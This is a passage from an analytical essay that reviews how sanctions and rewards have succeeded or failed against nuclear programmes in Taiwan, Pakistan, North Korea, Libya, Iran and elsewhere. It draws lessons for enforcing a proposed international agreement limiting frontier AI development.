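Some of the work resumed in the 1980s. It ended in 1988, when a senior Taiwanese nuclear engineer and CIA informant fled to the United States and Washington had the reactor closed for good. By then the sanctions laws had been in force for a decade, and Taiwan was as dependent as any state in Miller's sample. Another reviewer, Julia Macdonald, suggests that Taiwan's leaders may have believed the American threats from the start, but either feared that the United States would abandon them whatever they did or thought they could hide the work. If so, assurance and detection mattered as much as the size of the penalty. Jacob (2023), in a dissertation on Taiwan, Iraq, Libya and Iran, concludes that sanctions sometimes played a significant intermediary role in ending programmes, by limiting resources or changing a government's motives.

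Miller argues that pressure worked on these two states, though it usually fails on running programmes, because both began before the American threat was credible and so had not taken sanctions into account. Sanctions can also change a government's mind when they are harsher than it expected. Another reviewer, Matthew Fuhrmann, cites Iraq and, at least temporarily, Iran, which met broad international penalties when they may have expected only American ones.

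In both countries, the civilian nuclear industry gave Washington something to withhold. In separate work on nuclear energy, Miller argues that a civilian programme makes a weapons effort easier to detect and sanctions more costly for the state. According to the Belfer Center's summary of that research, states with a civilian programme have faced American sanctions more often than those without one.

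Iran can be compared with itself before and after the revolution of 1979. Miller reports that it began exploring nuclear weapons in the 1970s, when it was an American client, and that a credible threat of sanctions helped persuade it to scale back. After the revolution it broke with the United States and resumed the project. Its dependence had collapsed, which fits the theory that sanctions deter dependent states, but it had also lost its alliance and was soon at war with Iraq. Any of these changes could have revived its interest in a bomb.

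### Pakistan and the price of a waiver

Pakistan decided to build a bomb after losing the 1971 war to India. The United States suspended aid in 1977 over Pakistan's purchase of a French reprocessing plant, resumed it after France withdrew from the deal, and cut it off again in April 1979 over a secret enrichment plant. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan as a base for the Afghan resistance. In 1981 Congress allowed Ronald Reagan to waive the penalties under the Symington Amendment, and his administration assembled a package of about $3.2 billion in economic and military aid over six years.

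For most of the 1980s, Pakistan received large amounts of American aid while it learned to make weapons-grade uranium. The Pressler Amendment was supposed to set a limit by requiring the president to sign a certificate each year before aid could continue, but Reagan and then George H. W. Bush kept signing. Bush declined to sign in October 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, and the aid stopped. By then Pakistan could assemble a weapon, and it tested several in 1998.

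Pakistan depended on the United States enough for sanctions to hurt, so their failure was partly due to the threat's lack of credibility. Washington's offers of reward also lacked credibility. The reviewer Andrew Coe argues that they failed because Pakistan expected to receive the rewards whether or not it stopped its nuclear programme. Miller thinks that a more valuable offer, such as a stronger formal alliance, might have worked.

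The historian Jayita Sarkar, another reviewer, sees Pakistan as one of many exceptions. The Johnson administration decided in 1966 to do nothing about India's nuclear ambitions, the Carter administration waived restrictions to ship reactor fuel to India after the 1978 act, and Washington stayed publicly silent after a suspected South African test in 1979. She asks how a policy with so many exemptions can have deterred anyone. Miller replies that policy still changed markedly, because before 1964 the United States rarely threatened sanctions and even considered helping France acquire nuclear weapons, whereas afterwards it threatened and used sanctions much more often, including against allies. His answer is reasonable as a claim about averages, but a government that knows Washington needs it will pay more attention to the exceptions.

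### France and South Africa

France tested its first bomb in 1960. President Kennedy tried to persuade it to give up its arsenal, then offered missiles to carry its warheads if it joined a proposed NATO nuclear force in which the United States would hold a veto. Charles de Gaulle rejected the offer in January 1963.

France had its own nuclear industry and no longer needed American reconstruction aid. It also benefited from American forces in West Germany, which Washington could not withdraw to punish France without exposing the rest of Western Europe. Coe argues that France, like Pakistan, expected to receive rewards anyway. But France's programme came before Washington had a firm non-proliferation policy, so the case combines low dependence with a weak threat and does not show which mattered more.

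In the 1970s France gave up the sales of reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan after American pressure, though it would not give up its own weapons. The United States had much less influence over what French leaders regarded as essential to national independence than over commercial contracts.

South Africa began its programme in the 1970s, built six bombs and dismantled them after 1989. Some writers credit sanctions, but most of the pressure on the country concerned apartheid. Cuban troops were also leaving Angola at the time, the Soviet threat was receding, and the white government may have been unwilling to leave nuclear weapons to its successors. Miller counts the American sanctions aimed at the programme itself among the failures. Bell (2023) credits sanctions with deterring other states from starting programmes, but also lists American deals that kept the Israeli, South African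 and Pakistani arsenals out of public view, a much more modest aim than preventing those arsenals.

### Other explanations for restraint

Most states that could have built a bomb may never have wanted one, in which case the threat of sanctions had little to deter. A memo for a Stanton Foundation (2016) panel lists scholars' explanations for nuclear choices, including security needs, alliances, inducements from great powers, access to technology, domestic economic interests and national identity. The political scientist Etel Solingen argues that governments deeply integrated into the world economy tend to avoid nuclear weapons. Such governments also tend to have much to lose from sanctions, so their restraint would look like deterrence in the data even if they did not fear punishment.

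Miller's measure of dependence has a related problem. American troops on a country's soil are something it could lose, but they also reduce its need for a bomb, so in the inequality they raise L and lower V together. His comparison of periods partly answers this objection, because American protection also existed before 1976, yet dependent states such as South Korea and Taiwan still started programmes. Fear of abandonment drove both, which suggests that protection matters a great deal. The threat of sanctions probably deterred some states, but nobody can say how many of those that abstained would otherwise have built a bomb.

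The date of the change is also disputed. The NPT came into force in 1970, and in the mid-1970s the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sales. Fuhrmann points out that a statistical marker for the years after 1976 may pick up the treaty's effect, and that adding a second marker for the years after 1970 would be awkward because the two overlap. Miller replies that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976. This shows that the treaty was not enough at first, but many of the states that most worried Washington had not yet ratified it, so those years are weak evidence of what a widely accepted treaty could do.

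Miller asks why export restrictions would have restrained only states aligned with the United States. But he also finds that supply tightened. European allies exported enrichment or reprocessing technology to seven countries before 1980, and he finds no clear state-sponsored case afterwards. Export restrictions may therefore have made new programmes harder everywhere, while fear of sanctions helps explain why the few states that still started one were not American clients.

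Coe thinks that Miller neglects the Soviet Union. He and Jane Vaynman argue that if either superpower had let its allies acquire the bomb, the other would have done the same, and both would have lost influence. In their account, the superpowers therefore cooperated to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to allies and adversaries alike. Miller disputes part of their account of how the NPT came about. If Coe and Vaynman are broadly right, the American threat worked partly because a state that defied Washington could not count on Moscow for weapons. A regime led by the United States and China would be trying to reproduce that arrangement.

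Another criticism is that sanctions can make a government more determined. Petrovics's *The Right Tool for the Job* tracked how states with active weapons programmes expanded or reduced their enrichment and reprocessing plants between 1945 and 2012, and concluded that coercion often backfires. But the evidence that nuclear sanctions backfire is thin. States expanded their plants in 16.4 percent of the years when they faced such sanctions and 14.4 percent of the years when they did not, a gap of about four cases out of 208. Once Petrovics accounted for other policies and trends, nuclear sanctions had no statistically significant effect in either direction.

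The evidence is stronger for military force. States targeted in a militarised dispute had about 1.9 times the odds of expanding their programmes in the following year and about 2.8 times the odds of reducing them, though some of the reductions may reflect destroyed buildings. These results are relevant to the MIRI draft, which keeps military strikes as a backup to its sanctions. The study covers only states that already had programmes, so it does not contradict Miller's claim about states that never started one.

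### Two lessons for frontier AI

A threat of sanctions works best before a project begins. Most countries have no frontier AI project, so an AI regime could still deter them at that stage. Companies in the United States and China are already training frontier models, and other states have smaller efforts under way, so sanctions against those countries would have to compel them to stop or change existing work.

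Miller's figure of 3 successes in 22 may be too pessimistic for some of these smaller projects. No regime exists yet, so governments that support AI projects today did not start them in defiance of one. They are more like South Korea and Taiwan, which began their nuclear programmes before they had reason to expect sanctions, than like states that went ahead despite a known threat. A dependent state with a young project might therefore give it up when a regime first appears, while a state that starts later, knowing the penalties, would probably be harder to dissuade.

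Stating the penalties in advance would help with both groups. The American laws specified which acts would end a government's aid, but the MIRI draft has no comparable schedule of penalties. If each member could decide whether to punish, a holdout that supplied one of them with oil or military bases could reasonably expect that member to waive the penalties, as the United States did for Pakistan in the 1980s.

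The target must also depend on the states threatening sanctions. South Korea and Taiwan, unlike France, relied on the United States for their defence and for much of their nuclear power. For AI, the equivalent might be dependence on imported chips, rented computing power, export markets or military protection. Even a coalition led by Washington and Beijing would have little leverage over a large state that depended on neither.

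Dependence can also weaken. Macdonald warns that if the United States withdraws from its alliances, it will lose influence over its allies and give them more reason to want nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Endowment reported that South Korea, one of the clearest successes of American pressure, was again debating whether to build its own bomb in 2023.

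## Why sanctions did not stop North Korea

North Korea has traded almost nothing with the United States since the Korean War and has never relied on it for protection. By Miller's reasoning, an American threat of sanctions should have had little effect on its leaders. But the UN Security Council, with Chinese and Russian votes, later imposed some of the heaviest sanctions of modern times, and North Korea still went on building nuclear weapons. It matters why these sanctions failed because the MIRI draft cites North Korea as one of its two precedents for sanctions.

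### From a frozen reactor to about sixty warheads

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. When IAEA inspectors began inspections in 1992, they found signs that it had extracted more plutonium than it admitted. By June 1994 the Clinton administration was preparing UN sanctions and considering an air strike on the reactor at Yongbyon, but a visit to Pyongyang by former president Jimmy Carter opened the way to a deal. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze the reactor and its reprocessing plant. In return the United States promised 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year and two power reactors of a type less useful for making bombs. Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon, and the freeze held for eight years.

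The bargain collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, which offered another route to a bomb. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted the reactor and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, which no other member has done. It tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

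The Security Council responded within a week with Resolution 1718 and passed nine more sanctions resolutions by the end of 2017. These are the main ones:

| Resolution | What prompted it | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1718, October 2006 | First nuclear test | Bans on trade in heavy weapons and on sales of luxury goods |
| 1874, June 2009 | Second nuclear test | Ban on all arms exports; wider cargo searches |
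| 2094, March 2013 | Third nuclear test | Limits on banking and cash transfers |
| 2270, March 2016 | Fourth nuclear test | Ban on coal and iron exports, with a broad civilian exemption |
| 2321, November 2016 | Fifth nuclear test | Cap on coal exports |
| 2371, August 2017 | Intercontinental missile tests | Full ban on coal, iron, lead and seafood exports |
| 2375, September 2017 | Sixth nuclear test | Ban on textile exports; cap on refined oil imports |
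| 2397, December 2017 | Another intercontinental missile test | Refined oil cap cut to 500,000 barrels a year; workers abroad to return home by the end of 2019 |

Over the same years North Korea fired more than 120 ballistic missiles, according to a report on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

The UN Security Council has adopted no new sanctions resolution on North Korea since 2017. Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un met three times in 2018 and 2019 without reaching a nuclear agreement, and China and Russia later blocked new measures. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that had reported on violations, and the panel disbanded at the end of April. That October eleven states, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to do similar work outside the UN. Some Council members appear to think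 the team lacks the authority of a body with a Council mandate, according to the *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) from Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work.

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that North Korea had probably assembled around 60 warheads by January 2026 and had enough material for at least 90. SIPRI's estimate was 30 as recently as 2023 (*President Lee*, The Asia Business Daily). Other estimates vary widely because outsiders have to infer the number largely from plutonium and enriched uranium production. The head of the IAEA spoke in April 2026 of "a few dozen" warheads, while *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads* (Jung, 2025) reports a think tank's much higher figure. North Korea also continues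 to test missiles. Security Council Report lists launches of tactical ballistic missiles in May and June 2026, along with cruise missiles that, according to North Korean state media, use AI to find their targets at the end of their flight.

### What the sanctions cost

The sanctions of 2016 and 2017 seriously damaged North Korea's trade. In 2016 the country exported goods worth $2.8 billion and imported $3.7 billion, according to the OECD (2018). In 2018 its exports were $243 million, 86 percent less than in 2017, The Japan Times (2019) reported from South Korean trade data. China applied the sanctions strictly that year, and the analyst William Brown found that its purchases from North Korea fell by 88 percent.

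South Korea's central bank estimates that the North Korean economy shrank by 3.5 percent in 2017 and 4.1 percent in 2018, as Asia Times reported. The combined fall of about 7.5 percent is more than twice the average loss of 3.3 percent of GNP in the sanctions cases that Hufbauer and colleagues counted as successes. Drought also hurt North Korea in 2017, so the comparison is rough, but it is still hard to argue that the sanctions failed because they were mild.

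The economy has since recovered. Exports reached $469 million in 2025, the most since 2017 but only about a sixth of the 2016 level (The Korea Times, *N. Korea's exports hit 8-year high in 2025*, 2026). Central bank figures show that total output grew more than 3 percent each year from 2023 to 2025 and now exceeds its 2017 level (The Korea Times, *N. Korean economy grows over 3% for 3rd consecutive year in 2025*, 2026). The bank's officials credit cooperation with Russia, more trade with China and the government's own building projects.

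### Why the losses did not change the policy

North Korea's rulers had long avoided depending on foreign markets. Relative to national income, its trade in 2016 was about a third of South Korea's, according to the OECD. After decades of embargo, the United States had almost no trade left to withdraw, and by 2025 China accounted for 98 percent of North Korea's trade. Haggard and Noland (2009) argued in *Sanctioning North Korea* that a small country dependent on foreign trade should be highly vulnerable to pressure, but the nuclear crisis had pushed North Korea towards China and other partners that had little interest in applying it.

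The government can also make ordinary people bear the losses, as white-ruled Rhodesia's did. In *Hard Target* (2016), Haggard and Noland expect authoritarian governments in general to do this. They cite the famine of the mid-1990s to show how much suffering North Korea's government could survive. The economy had collapsed after Soviet support ended, and they estimate that between 600,000 and a million people died, or 3 to 5 percent of the population. They think relatively minor changes in economic strategy could have largely prevented the famine, but the leadership was unwilling to make full use of foreign food supplies. They doubt that outside powers could ever agree on sanctions nearly as damaging, or that North Korea's leaders would necessarily give way if they did. In their view, only measures aimed narrowly at the leadership are likely to work.

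Rewards have not worked well either. Investment and trade are supposed to tempt a government, but North Korean propaganda has called economic reform "honey-coated poison". *A Roundtable Review of Hard Target* (Sino-NK, 2018) summarises the book as finding that North Korea keeps whatever inducements it can control and escalates when punished.

China probably did the most to limit the damage. It voted for all ten resolutions, and the trade figures for 2018 show that it could enforce them. But while it was willing to make North Korea poorer, it would not risk the collapse of the state, which could send refugees into China and put an American ally on its border. So even in 2018 China sold North Korea goods worth about $2 billion. DW lists fuel, food, machinery and electronics among the imports the North Korean economy depends on, and almost all of them come from China. The Institute for the Study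 of War's *Korean Peninsula Update* (2026) reported that trade between the two countries in April 2026 was the highest for any month in eight years, and that Xi Jinping visited North Korea in June.

Russia voted for sanctions on North Korea but later traded with it for weapons. South Korea's intelligence service believes that between September 2023 and April 2026 North Korea sent Russia large quantities of artillery shells and hundreds of short-range ballistic missiles in exchange for drone and missile technology, according to an opposition lawmaker quoted in *N. Korea exports 1.5 mil. tons of coal in 2025 despite sanctions* (The Korea Times, 2026). North Korea also sent about 15,000 combat troops. Its heavy and chemical industries grew by 10.7 percent in 2024, the fastest rate since South Korea began making estimates in 1991, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *What to Make of North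 Korea's Fastest Economic Growth Since 2016*. Weapons for Russia account for much of that growth.

*From Compliance to Defiance*, a thesis comparing North Korea with Iran, argues that sanctioned states can now turn to rising powers for support because American dominance has declined. This explains Russia's conduct better than China's. China cut its purchases from North Korea most sharply in 2018, during its trade war with the United States, so a patron's interest in a particular dispute can outweigh its rivalry with the country leading the sanctions.

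### Income that sanctions did not reach

North Korea's recorded imports exceeded its exports by $2.19 billion in 2025, and theft was one source of money to pay for the difference. Its hackers stole more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency that year, according to the *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (Global Sanctions, 2026). The monitoring team found that one attack, on the exchange Bybit in February, accounted for $1.4 billion (Dawn, *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*).

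North Korea also earns money from workers abroad. MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans were working in at least 17 countries, mostly China and Russia, although Resolution 2397 required their return by 2019. The government takes 80 to 90 percent of their wages and earned between $450 million and $800 million from them in 2025. Russia admits some of these workers on student visas, and some assemble military drones in Russian factories.

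The stolen cryptocurrency and even the low estimate for wages add up to more than the recorded trade deficit. The sums are not strictly comparable, because part of the stolen money is lost in laundering and the trade figures leave out smuggling and arms deals. South Korean intelligence estimates that North Korea exported about 1.5 million tons of coal in 2025, despite a total UN ban, and imported more than seven times as much refined oil as the legal cap allows.

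Enforcement has also changed how North Korea buys banned goods. Park (2017), who studied the country's state trading companies with Jim Walsh of MIT, told a US Senate committee that higher risk led Chinese middlemen to charge higher commissions. The higher pay helped create a more efficient market for these goods. In a piece for the National Bureau of Asian Research, Park argued that sanctions ended up strengthening the state's procurement. That may be too strong as a general conclusion, since the commissions were themselves a cost, but it shows why a ban can become less effective over time.

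### A weapon worth more than the penalties

North Korean leaders seem to regard nuclear weapons as protection against an invasion or a foreign-backed uprising. State media have pointed to Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi as rulers who lost power after giving up their nuclear programmes. The constitution has described the country as a nuclear state since 2012. When the monitoring states restated their support for sanctions in October 2026, the foreign ministry objected that they were denying this constitutional status and said pressure would "never work", according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). A government would say that in public whether or not sanctions were hurting it, so North Korea's conduct is better evidence. In twenty years it has never given up the weapons it has built.

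If North Korea's leaders believe they might not survive without the bomb, economic losses are unlikely to outweigh its value unless they are severe enough to bring the leaders down. In the deterrence formula, the value of success is then close to the value of everything they have. Wallensteen and Bekaj (2025), in *Preventing Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that pressure can also harden a government's resolve by seeming to confirm its claims of foreign hostility. Petrovics, however, found no clear sign of this effect across nuclear programmes.

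The timing of the sanctions also helped North Korea. Each round came after a test had succeeded or at least taught the engineers something, and the early rounds did little economic damage. The Council banned luxury goods in 2006 but did not fully ban coal exports until August 2017, when North Korea had already conducted five nuclear tests. By then the government had spent a decade adjusting its trade and building its smuggling networks. The sanctions scholar George Lopez argues that if sanctions are going to change a state's behaviour, they will most likely do so within two and a half years (cited in Davenport, 2025, *Sanctions for Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation*). Harsher measures in 2006 might have worked better, but China and Russia would probably have vetoed them.

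### Did anyone really try?

Defenders of sanctions reply that states enforced them seriously for only a short time. The evidence partly supports them. North Korean exports collapsed in 2018, and at the Hanoi summit in February 2019 Kim offered to dismantle the nuclear facilities at Yongbyon if the United States lifted the main sanctions of 2016 and 2017. Trump wanted more and refused. The offer suggests that the sanctions hurt enough to make Kim bargain, but he would have kept his existing warheads and other sites.

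An earlier episode is also ambiguous. In September 2005 the US Treasury accused Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, of laundering money for North Korea. Macau's authorities froze about $25 million, and other banks became wary of North Korean business. North Korea walked out of nuclear talks and, a year later, tested its first nuclear device. But after the United States arranged the return of the money in 2007, North Korea shut down its Yongbyon reactor for a time. Haggard and Noland concluded in 2009 that Washington could still gain some leverage by targeting the foreign banks and other intermediaries North Korea used, but they did not expect this to make the government give up its weapons.

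The closest test of complete enforcement came during the COVID-19 pandemic, when North Korea closed its own borders in 2020. Its exports fell to $89 million that year and $82 million in 2021, according to The Asia Business Daily's *North Korea's Exports Hit Five-Year High Last Year at $360 Million*. This was a deeper cut than the coalition had achieved in 2018. The government survived, and once the borders began to reopen in 2022, it was launching missiles at a record rate. A foreign blockade might have frightened the leadership more, because they could not have ended it at will. Still, the closure weakens the claim that somewhat stricter enforcement would have ended the programme.

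It is more plausible that sanctions slowed the programme. The Republic of Agora (2024) republished research on North Korean procurement which concluded that the arsenal will rely on imported technology in the medium to long term, so restrictions can still raise its cost and delay it. But nobody knows how many warheads the country would have had without sanctions. Pakistan, which tested nuclear weapons eight years before North Korea, has about 170 warheads by Kristensen and Korda's estimate, but its economy is far larger, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of sanctions. SIPRI's estimate for North Korea has doubled since 2023, which suggests that any delay sanctions caused is shrinking.

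### What carries over to frontier AI

North Korea could resist punishment for decades partly because its first route to a bomb needed little from abroad. The Yongbyon reactor follows a British design from the 1950s that uses graphite and natural uranium, and North Korea has its own uranium ore. By contrast, a state that wants to train frontier models needs many thousands of advanced chips, which North Korea and all but a few other countries cannot make.

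North Korea could afford the chips. At 2025 prices, the $2 billion its hackers stole that year would buy about 64,000 H100s, enough to pass the MIRI draft's prohibited threshold in less than five hours. Buildings, networking and electricity would add to the cost, but finding a willing seller would be harder than finding the money. Middlemen would have the same incentive that Park found in China, because a ban raises the prices they can charge. But they would have to move thousands of servers to a site that foreign intelligence services could probably find.

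A patron would also have to do more for an AI holdout than China has done for North Korea's nuclear programme. China sold North Korea food and fuel, which kept the state from collapsing while North Korean engineers built the weapons. The same supplies would keep a holdout solvent, but would not give it the means to train a model. Someone would also have to deliver chips or rent out computing power, which would openly breach the agreement if the supplier had signed it. A coalition that included both the United States and China could therefore tolerate a good deal of ordinary trade with a poor holdout, provided its members withheld chips and computing power.

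Russia voted for every UN sanctions resolution against North Korea up to 2017. It later needed shells for its war in Ukraine and got them from North Korea, and if South Korean intelligence is right, it gave military technology in partial exchange. A member of an AI agreement might likewise supply chips to a state outside the agreement if it needed something badly enough from that state.

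## Libya in 2003 and Iran in 2015: sanctions combined with rewards

Libya and Iran, like North Korea, had little trade with the United States and no American protection to lose. Yet Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and Iran accepted strict limits on its own in 2015. In both cases negotiators offered relief from sanctions as well as threatening more. What happened after the two deals is the main reason another government might distrust a similar offer.

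### How Libya came to disarm

The United States stopped buying Libyan oil in 1982 and banned almost all trade with Libya in 1986, mainly over Muammar Gaddafi's support for terrorism. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. In 1992, after Gaddafi refused to hand over two Libyans accused of the attack, the UN Security Council banned arms sales to Libya and flights to and from the country. A year later the Council froze some Libyan funds abroad and banned sales of some oil equipment to Libya. It never banned Libyan oil exports, which European refineries wanted. A 1996 American law added secondary sanctions on foreign companies that invested heavily in Libya's oil and gas.

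None of these measures concerned nuclear weapons. Gaddafi surrendered the suspects for trial in April 1999, and the Council suspended its sanctions. American, British and Libyan officials then began secret talks. The Libyans offered to discuss giving up their chemical weapons, but the Clinton administration wanted to settle Lockerbie first. In August 2003 Libya accepted responsibility for the attack and agreed to pay up to $10 million for each victim. Libya was to pay in stages, as the UN lifted its sanctions, the United States lifted its own, and Washington removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

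The weapons talks restarted in March 2003, when Libyan officials approached British intelligence a few days before the invasion of Iraq. In October American and European authorities diverted a German ship, the BBC China, to an Italian port. It was carrying thousands of parts for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, supplied by the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. On 19 December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and admit inspectors.

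The inspectors found that Libya was a long way from a bomb. It had bought some uranium ready for enrichment, ordered about 10,000 advanced centrifuges, and obtained warhead drawings that its engineers were not competent to assess. It had assembled only a few small groups of older centrifuges and produced no significant amount of enriched uranium. In early 2004 American aircraft and ships took the most sensitive equipment to Tennessee.

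### What changed Gaddafi's mind

Members of the Bush administration credited the invasion of Iraq with Libya's decision to disarm. Zeb (2025), in *Dark Side of the Moon*, takes a similar view, though he thinks the prospect of foreign investment mattered too. He regards Libya as a case of diplomacy backed by the threat of overwhelming force, not a victory for sanctions. The dates only partly fit this view. Libya offered to discuss its weapons in 1999, when nobody was threatening to invade, but it kept ordering centrifuges over the next four years, so the offer does not prove that Gaddafi had already decided to disarm.

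The political scientists Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock compared three periods of pressure on Libya in *Who "Won" Libya?* (2005). The Reagan administration bombed Tripoli in 1986 and imposed sanctions almost alone, and Libyan terrorism continued. The multilateral sanctions of the 1990s achieved more, and the secret talks after 1999 achieved the most. Jentleson and Whytock conclude that pressure worked once the United States asked for a change of policy rather than a change of ruler, matched Libyan concessions with steps of its own, and made credible threats. Libya's economy also needed foreign money and technology by then, and influential officials around Gaddafi wanted to reopen the country.

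In the deterrence formula, dropping the demand for Gaddafi's removal lowered r, the chance that he would suffer sanctions even if he complied. The seizure of the ship exposed Libya's supplier, which lowered q, the programme's chance of success. The invasion of Iraq probably hastened the decision, but Gaddafi seems unlikely to have trusted a settlement without the earlier bargain over Lockerbie. The programme he gave up was also of modest value because his engineers were making little progress. Libya is therefore a weak guide to what a state with a working project would accept.

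### Iran's oil and the 2015 deal

Iran's enrichment programme was much more advanced than Libya's, and the United States had almost no trade with Iran left to cut. Washington therefore put pressure on Iran's customers. A 2010 law threatened to shut foreign banks out of the American financial system if they dealt with blacklisted Iranian banks. Another law, passed at the end of 2011, extended the threat to banks that handled oil payments through Iran's central bank, unless their countries kept reducing their purchases of Iranian oil. The European Union stopped buying the oil in July 2012 and barred its insurers from covering the tankers.

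Iran's crude exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013, and its currency lost more than half its value. Its nuclear programme still grew, from about 8,500 installed centrifuges in mid-2010 to about 19,000 in late 2013.

The United States also changed its negotiating position. It had long demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, but in secret talks in Oman, American officials indicated that they could accept limited enrichment under inspection. The talks began before June 2013, when Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani president on a promise to seek relief from sanctions. An interim agreement followed in November, and in July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China.

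| | Late 2013 | Limit under the 2015 deal | June 2025, before the strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest enrichment (a bomb needs about 90 percent) | Nearly 20 percent | 3.67 percent for 15 years | 60 percent |
| Stock of enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg for 15 years | More than 9,000 kg |
| Installed centrifuges | About 19,000 | About 6,100 for 10 years | More than 20,000, many of them faster models |

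Iran also agreed to rebuild a reactor that could have produced plutonium and to let inspectors monitor its uranium supply chain from the mines onwards. American officials estimated that these limits lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

In exchange, the UN and the EU lifted most of their nuclear sanctions in January 2016, and the United States stopped penalising foreigners who did business with Iran, though it still barred its own companies from doing so. Iran recovered tens of billions of dollars frozen abroad, and its oil exports soon rose above 2 million barrels a day. Under the deal's "snapback" clause, any of the other parties could bring back the UN sanctions by complaining of a serious breach, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto their return.

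### Compliance, withdrawal and expansion

IAEA inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, apart from two small breaches of a cap on heavy water in 2016. The rewards were less reliable. Large European banks stayed away because they feared the remaining American rules. Davenport notes that lifting sanctions did not by itself bring the economic benefits Iran expected.

Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran deal in May 2018. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal left out Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups abroad. The European governments tried to preserve the deal, but their companies chose the American market over the Iranian one. A European payment channel, built to avoid American penalties, completed only one transaction. Iran stayed within the limits for another year, then broke them one after another. By April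 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent.

Iran before and after 2018 is about as close as the record comes to a controlled comparison. Between 2012 and 2015 the United States and its partners halved Iran's oil exports, offered relief on terms that Iran could meet, and reached a deal. After 2018 the Trump administration cut the exports further, for a time to below half a million barrels a day, and demanded an end to enrichment along with major changes in Iran's foreign policy. The harsher sanctions did not produce a better result, and Iran expanded its nuclear programme. The comparison is imperfect, because by then Iran had also learned that a new president could cancel an agreement, and from about 2020 Chinese refiners were buying growing amounts of its oil.

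### War and the missing uranium

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's governing board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and the next day Israel began bombing. On 22 June American B-2 bombers struck the nuclear sites at Fordo, Isfahan and Natanz, according to Anews' *Iran's nuclear chief signals 'possible dilution' of 60% enriched uranium* (2026). Britain, France and Germany then used the snapback clause, and the UN sanctions returned on 28 September, although Russia and China denied that this was legal. Iran had already lost most of its lawful oil trade, and its enrichment plants had been bombed, so it had little left to lose from the renewed sanctions.

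In February 2026 American and Iranian officials were negotiating again. Iran's nuclear chief said the country might dilute its uranium enriched to 60 percent if the United States lifted all sanctions. On 18 February the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the two sides had agreed on "guiding principles", according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran war timeline*. Ten days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

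A second bargain lasted about three weeks. On 17 June 2026 Trump signed an agreement under which Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium and could immediately sell oil freely. WPLG's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reported that the draft would waive American sanctions without permanently ending them. According to WTOP's *Is an Iran deal 'over' and war back on?* (2026), the United States bombed dozens of targets and reinstated the oil sanctions on 7 July, after accusations that Iran had struck three ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Whichever side was more to blame, a waiver that one government can cancel in a day is a weak reward for giving up uranium that took years to make.

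Nobody outside Iran now knows the state of its nuclear programme. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent before the 2025 strikes. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that this would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further, and that the agency believes more than 200 kg remains at one site. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran has admitted inspectors only to the Bushehr power station, which the strikes did not damage. Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran* reports that the agency does not know the exact location of another enrichment plant that Iran declared in June 2025. Sources differ on how much the 2026 war has added to the damage. Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026) records an attack on Natanz in March, while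 a November report describes no major strikes on nuclear sites since 2025.

Even sanctions combined with a naval blockade and nine months of war have not yet produced the concessions the United States wants from Iran. In September 2026 the IAEA board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, where Russia and China can veto any new penalty. Iran says it remains in the NPT. By late November its talks with the United States had stalled. The United States wanted a written guarantee that Iran would eliminate its enriched uranium and never resume enrichment, and Iran refused to send the uranium abroad. On 2 December the US Treasury claimed that its latest sanctions had halted Iran's oil trade (IBTimes UK, *Trump Delays Iran Decision to January*). Two days later Trump suggested that he might soon resume large-scale strikes (Swan, *Trump calls Iran war's political toll a 'small price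 to pay'*).

### What other governments can learn from this

Gaddafi received much of what he had been promised. The United States lifted its main trade sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. But in 2011 he sent troops against an uprising, the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and NATO aircraft helped the rebels overthrow him. Miller notes in his essay for CNAS that the overthrow came only eight years after Gaddafi had disarmed in return for sanctions relief and informal assurances about his security.

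Defenders of NATO's 2011 intervention can fairly answer that nobody had promised to protect Gaddafi from his own people, and that his programme might not have produced a bomb by then anyway. Other leaders who watched what happened to him may not care about either point. In March 2011, Khamenei pointed to Libya as proof that Iran had been right not to give up its nuclear facilities.

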